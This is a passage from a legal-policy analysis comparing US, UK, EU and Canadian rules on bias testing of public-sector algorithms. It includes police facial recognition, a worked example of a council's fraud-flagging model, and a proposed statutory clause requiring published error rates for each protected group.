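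An agency that used software to pick benefit claims for a fraud check could argue that the officer's findings, not the software, were the principal basis for stopping a payment. The Canadian directive would cover the same software because the software supports the decision.

The memo treats equality narrowly. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* quotes its aim of mitigating "any unlawful discrimination", whereas the Biden administration's 2024 memo told agencies to look for unjustified disparities between groups and reduce them. The word "unlawful" matters more because in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to abandon, as far as the law allowed, liability for disparate impact, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. An agency could therefore find a large racial gap in error rates and conclude that the memo did not require it to fix the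 gap.

An agency that does not follow the required practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* adds that agencies must report waivers to OMB and disclose them publicly. On paper, the requirement to stop using the system is a tougher consequence than any in the EU or Canadian rules. But the agency judges its own compliance, and nobody outside it has a clear right to dispute that judgment.

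The executive order that the memo implements states, as such orders usually do, that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. American courts have generally treated OMB memos the same way, as instructions to officials. Someone harmed by a biased system would have to sue under the general statute on "arbitrary" agency action, as environmental challengers do, and could cite the memo only as evidence of what a careful agency would have done. The rules can also change quickly. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the Biden and Trump administrations have both issued major guidance of this kind, and the second memo replaced the first after about a year.

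### The UK's plan for facial recognition

The British government intends to put its rules on facial recognition into a statute. It published its decision on 4 November 2026, after a consultation that ran from December 2025 to February 2026. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises specific powers and obligations for the police and other public bodies, and an independent body to monitor compliance and enforce standards. The rules would apply in England and Wales and form part of a Police Reform Bill, which ministers had not introduced by mid-November.

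The Home Office said that any technology used by law enforcement must be "rigorously and independently tested" for bias by age, gender or race. Its earlier *Consultation on a new legal framework* said that the government already required such tests for every facial recognition algorithm it funded, and that the equality duty requires police forces to understand any bias in their technology. The plan would therefore extend the testing requirement to software that forces buy with their own money, and make someone responsible for checking that they comply.

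The announcement leaves open several points that decided earlier disputes. It names three characteristics, while the equality duty covers eight, so a force could pass without learning how its software treats people with facial disfigurements. It also sets no limit on differences between groups. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) judged the same Corsight software equitable or not depending on the threshold and the size of the watchlist, so "tested for bias" means little until someone specifies those settings. The consultation paper suggested that the new body could write such rules into a code for Parliament to approve, and could require testing during use as well as before it. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government now wants continuing review of systems.

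In extreme cases, the body could ask a court for an injunction to stop a force from using the technology, without having to find a victim or raise money from donors. Individuals could probably sue too, because judicial review is normally available against a public body that breaks a statute, unless the bill excludes it.

### How critics and supporters answered

The Home Office received 1,261 completed online responses and 588 by email, and did not treat them as representative of the public. A Home Office survey of 3,920 adults, which is a better guide to opinion, found that 59% thought using live facial recognition to fight crime was always or usually acceptable, and 8% thought it never was.

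Campaigners and industry agreed that Parliament should legislate. Big Brother Watch complained in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that facial recognition had spread through police forces and private companies without any specific law. techUK, a trade association, said its members supported clear and consistent regulation. They disagreed about how hard it should be to get permission.

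Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) wanted the strictest rules. Their *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* proposed making it an offence to use these technologies except as the law allows. High-risk uses would need permission from an independent regulator, and police could use only technology that had already passed certification. Their interviews with police officers suggested a reason for such rules, finding a "worrying susceptibility" to suppliers who repackage basic tools as bespoke AI without explaining how they work.

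William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, similarly argued in *Commissioner's response to the live facial recognition consultation* (2026) that self-regulation could not safeguard human rights, and that police should not use a technology without solid scientific evidence that it works. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, called for compulsory human rights impact assessments and published figures on how systems perform for different groups. Liberty favoured a model inspired by the EU AI Act in its response to the consultation, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*.

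Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, preferred a layered approach, in which an Act would set general rules and safeguards, and secondary legislation would add detailed rules for particular technologies. This would be easier to update, but it would also leave more to ministers, who can change secondary legislation with less scrutiny from Parliament.

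The government adopted some of the critics' ideas, including the regulator, the statutory code and the power to seek injunctions. It has not adopted the proposed offence or committed to requiring permission in advance. Police figures welcomed the plan. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, expected the technology to catch many more criminals with proper safeguards. Privacy groups still called live facial recognition "an indiscriminate tool", according to TechRadar's *Civil liberty groups say the UK police's live facial recognition tech is*.

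Webster's reaction is more useful than either because he supports the plan. In the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked which safeguards would go into the Act itself and which into the code, who would decide whether a technology was acceptable, and whether the new body would have enough money. The choice between Act and code matters a good deal in court, because a force that uses untested software breaks the law if the Act bans it, but may be able to depart from the code for a good reason if only the code requires a test.

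### A council and its supplier's fairness summary

A hypothetical English council pays housing benefit to 10,000 households and buys a model to select claims for fraud checks. When the model flags a claim, the council stops paying until an officer finishes the check. The supplier states in a two-page fairness summary that the model is "more than 90% accurate" for both disabled and non-disabled claimants. Officials copy this into the equality impact assessment, and a councillor approves the contract.

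The summary could be true and still hide a serious difference. Suppose that 3,000 of the households include a disabled person and that 2% of claims in each group are fraudulent:

| | Households with a disabled person | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 60 | 140 |
| Claims the model flags | 240 | 210 |
| Frauds it catches | 30 | 70 |
| Honest households it flags | 210 | 140 |
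| Accuracy | 92% | 97% |
| Share of honest households it flags | 7.1% | 2.0% |

An honest household with a disabled person is three and a half times as likely as another honest household to lose its payments temporarily. Accuracy, the share of claims the model classifies correctly, is a poor measure of this disparity because fraud is rare. A model that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate for both groups.

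The council could have found the difference before signing. Disability can affect the amount of benefit, so the council's files would often show which households include a disabled person. It could have run the model on last year's claims and compared the results. South Wales Police had no comparable records of passers-by.

#### What a claimant could win under the equality duty

A disabled tenant whose payments stopped for six weeks could seek judicial review. She would argue that the council had relied on a supplier's assurance it never examined, as the force did in *Bridges*. She could also show that the council had reason to be suspicious of this type of software, because in 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions released an internal analysis that found differences by age, disability and nationality in a model it used to check claims for benefit advances.

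After *RR v Enfield*, the claimant would need to connect the missing figures to a decision. She could do so easily, because the council could have refused to buy the model or raised the score at which it flags a claim. The council would answer that it had obtained evidence before buying and had considered disability, and that judges should not read its assessment too legalistically.

She would probably win if nobody at the council had asked what "accurate" meant or whose claims the supplier had used in testing. If an analyst had asked, checked the answers and explained them to the councillor, the council would probably win, even if another expert would have run more tests.

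If she won, she would get a declaration and perhaps an order quashing the decision to use the model. The council could then look at the true figures and decide to keep the model. She would get no compensation for the six weeks unless she also proved discrimination.

#### What she could win under Article 27

If the council were in an EU country after December 2027, it would first have to decide whether the model was high-risk. The Act's list covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The supplier might argue that choosing claims to check is none of these, but that argument looks weak when a flag stops the payments.

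The supplier's summary would be more useful to the council here than in England. Under Article 27(2), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a deployer may "in similar cases" rely on an impact assessment that the provider has carried out. The tenant could reply that two pages on accuracy are not an impact assessment, and that the cases cannot be called similar until someone has compared the other city's claimants with this city's. She could also cite recital 96 in the Act's preamble, which the firm reproduces too, and under which deployers should consider relevant information "including but not limited to" what the provider supplies. Recitals help judges interpret the Act but impose no duties.

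She would most likely gain information. She could demand an explanation of the model's role, complain to the market surveillance authority without a lawyer, and ask the national equality body to obtain the assessment. If the equality body got the system tested, it would find the 7.1% and 2.0% figures, and the regulator could then press the council to fix or withdraw the model. But either body might be too busy to act, and she could not count on a court to hear her complaint about the assessment. In England she would need a lawyer and money within three months, but she would have a much better chance of a ruling.

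### A clause that a court could apply

A legislature that wanted judges to examine the substance of an assessment could borrow from both systems. For example, it could enact this:

> A public authority must not use a high-risk system on the public until it has taken reasonable steps to find out how often the system, as the authority will use it, makes mistakes about people in each protected group, and has published the results.

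Each part of this would make a challenge easier, and each would cost something.

A rule that an authority "must not use" a system "until" it has been assessed makes the assessment a condition of use, so a judge could halt the system without having to decide whether it was biased. The Canadian trial judge planned something similar for the risk scores in *Ewert*. The objection is that people could use such a rule to cause delay. American opponents of pipelines and railways have used omissions in impact statements to hold up projects they disliked for other reasons, and a company that lost the contract for a council's software might do the same. Applying the rule only to a short list of high-risk uses would reduce this problem, as would a power to let a useful system continue for a few months while the authority completes its tests.

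Article 27 requires a description of risks, which an authority can write without measuring anything. A duty to take "reasonable steps to establish how often" a system "makes mistakes" would let a judge ask what test the authority had done and whether that test could have shown the error rate. The words "reasonable steps" would still leave the choice of method to the authority, so judges should not have to choose between rival statisticians.

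Testing costs money, though, and most of it would be wasted if every force repeated NPL's volunteer trials on the same product. The new British oversight body could instead commission one good test of each product and publish the results. Forces would then have to check only what was specific to them, such as their threshold and watchlist.

The words "as the authority will use it" would prevent the council from relying on its supplier's results unless it knew they came from similar claimants and settings. It would need the method and figures behind the summary. Some suppliers would refuse to disclose them or charge more, and a small council might end up with fewer bidders. The same words would require a new check after a police force lowered its threshold or installed a new algorithm. Suppliers update software often, so the law would need an exemption for minor changes, and lawyers would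 argue about what counted as minor. The Canadian rule about "significant" modifications already has that difficulty.

**"Each protected group"** is the most burdensome phrase to comply with. Authorities often don't know people's religion or sexual orientation, and may have no good reason to ask. Small groups also make results unreliable. Suppose a council has 60 Black claimants, and its model flags 5% of claims whatever the claimant's race. It would flag about three of the 60 on average, but about 8% of the time it would flag six or more by chance alone, at least double the normal rate. The council could waste months investigating a difference that did not exist, or miss a real one. A better rule would require each authority to measure what it reliably can and explain what it left out. Several councils could also pool their results.

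**"Has published the results."** Publication would let charities read the results without years of freedom of information requests, and the time limit for a claim could start from that date. The tribunal that kept the Home Office's sham marriage criteria secret accepted the usual objection, that people will learn to beat the system. Error rates for each group reveal far less than the criteria do, and NPL has already published them for police software. Authorities might write more cautiously once they know that a claimant's lawyer will read the results, but a duty to publish figures would be harder to evade in this way than a duty to publish an explanation.

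Someone would still have to enforce the clause. If the law relied on individuals to sue, it would mostly help those with a charity's support, because few people would pay to litigate over a short police stop or a delayed payment. If it relied on a regulator alone, people would have no recourse when the regulator was short of staff or reluctant to confront the police. Allowing both would expose authorities to two sets of proceedings over the same software. Parliament could reduce the duplication by letting judges pause a claim for a fixed period while the regulator investigates.

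Legislators would also have to decide what happens when an authority tests late and argues that an earlier test would have changed nothing. In England, a judge who considers this highly likely must currently refuse a remedy in most cases. An exception for systems not tested on time would remove the incentive to delay testing, but a court might then have to stop software that turned out to treat everyone alike.
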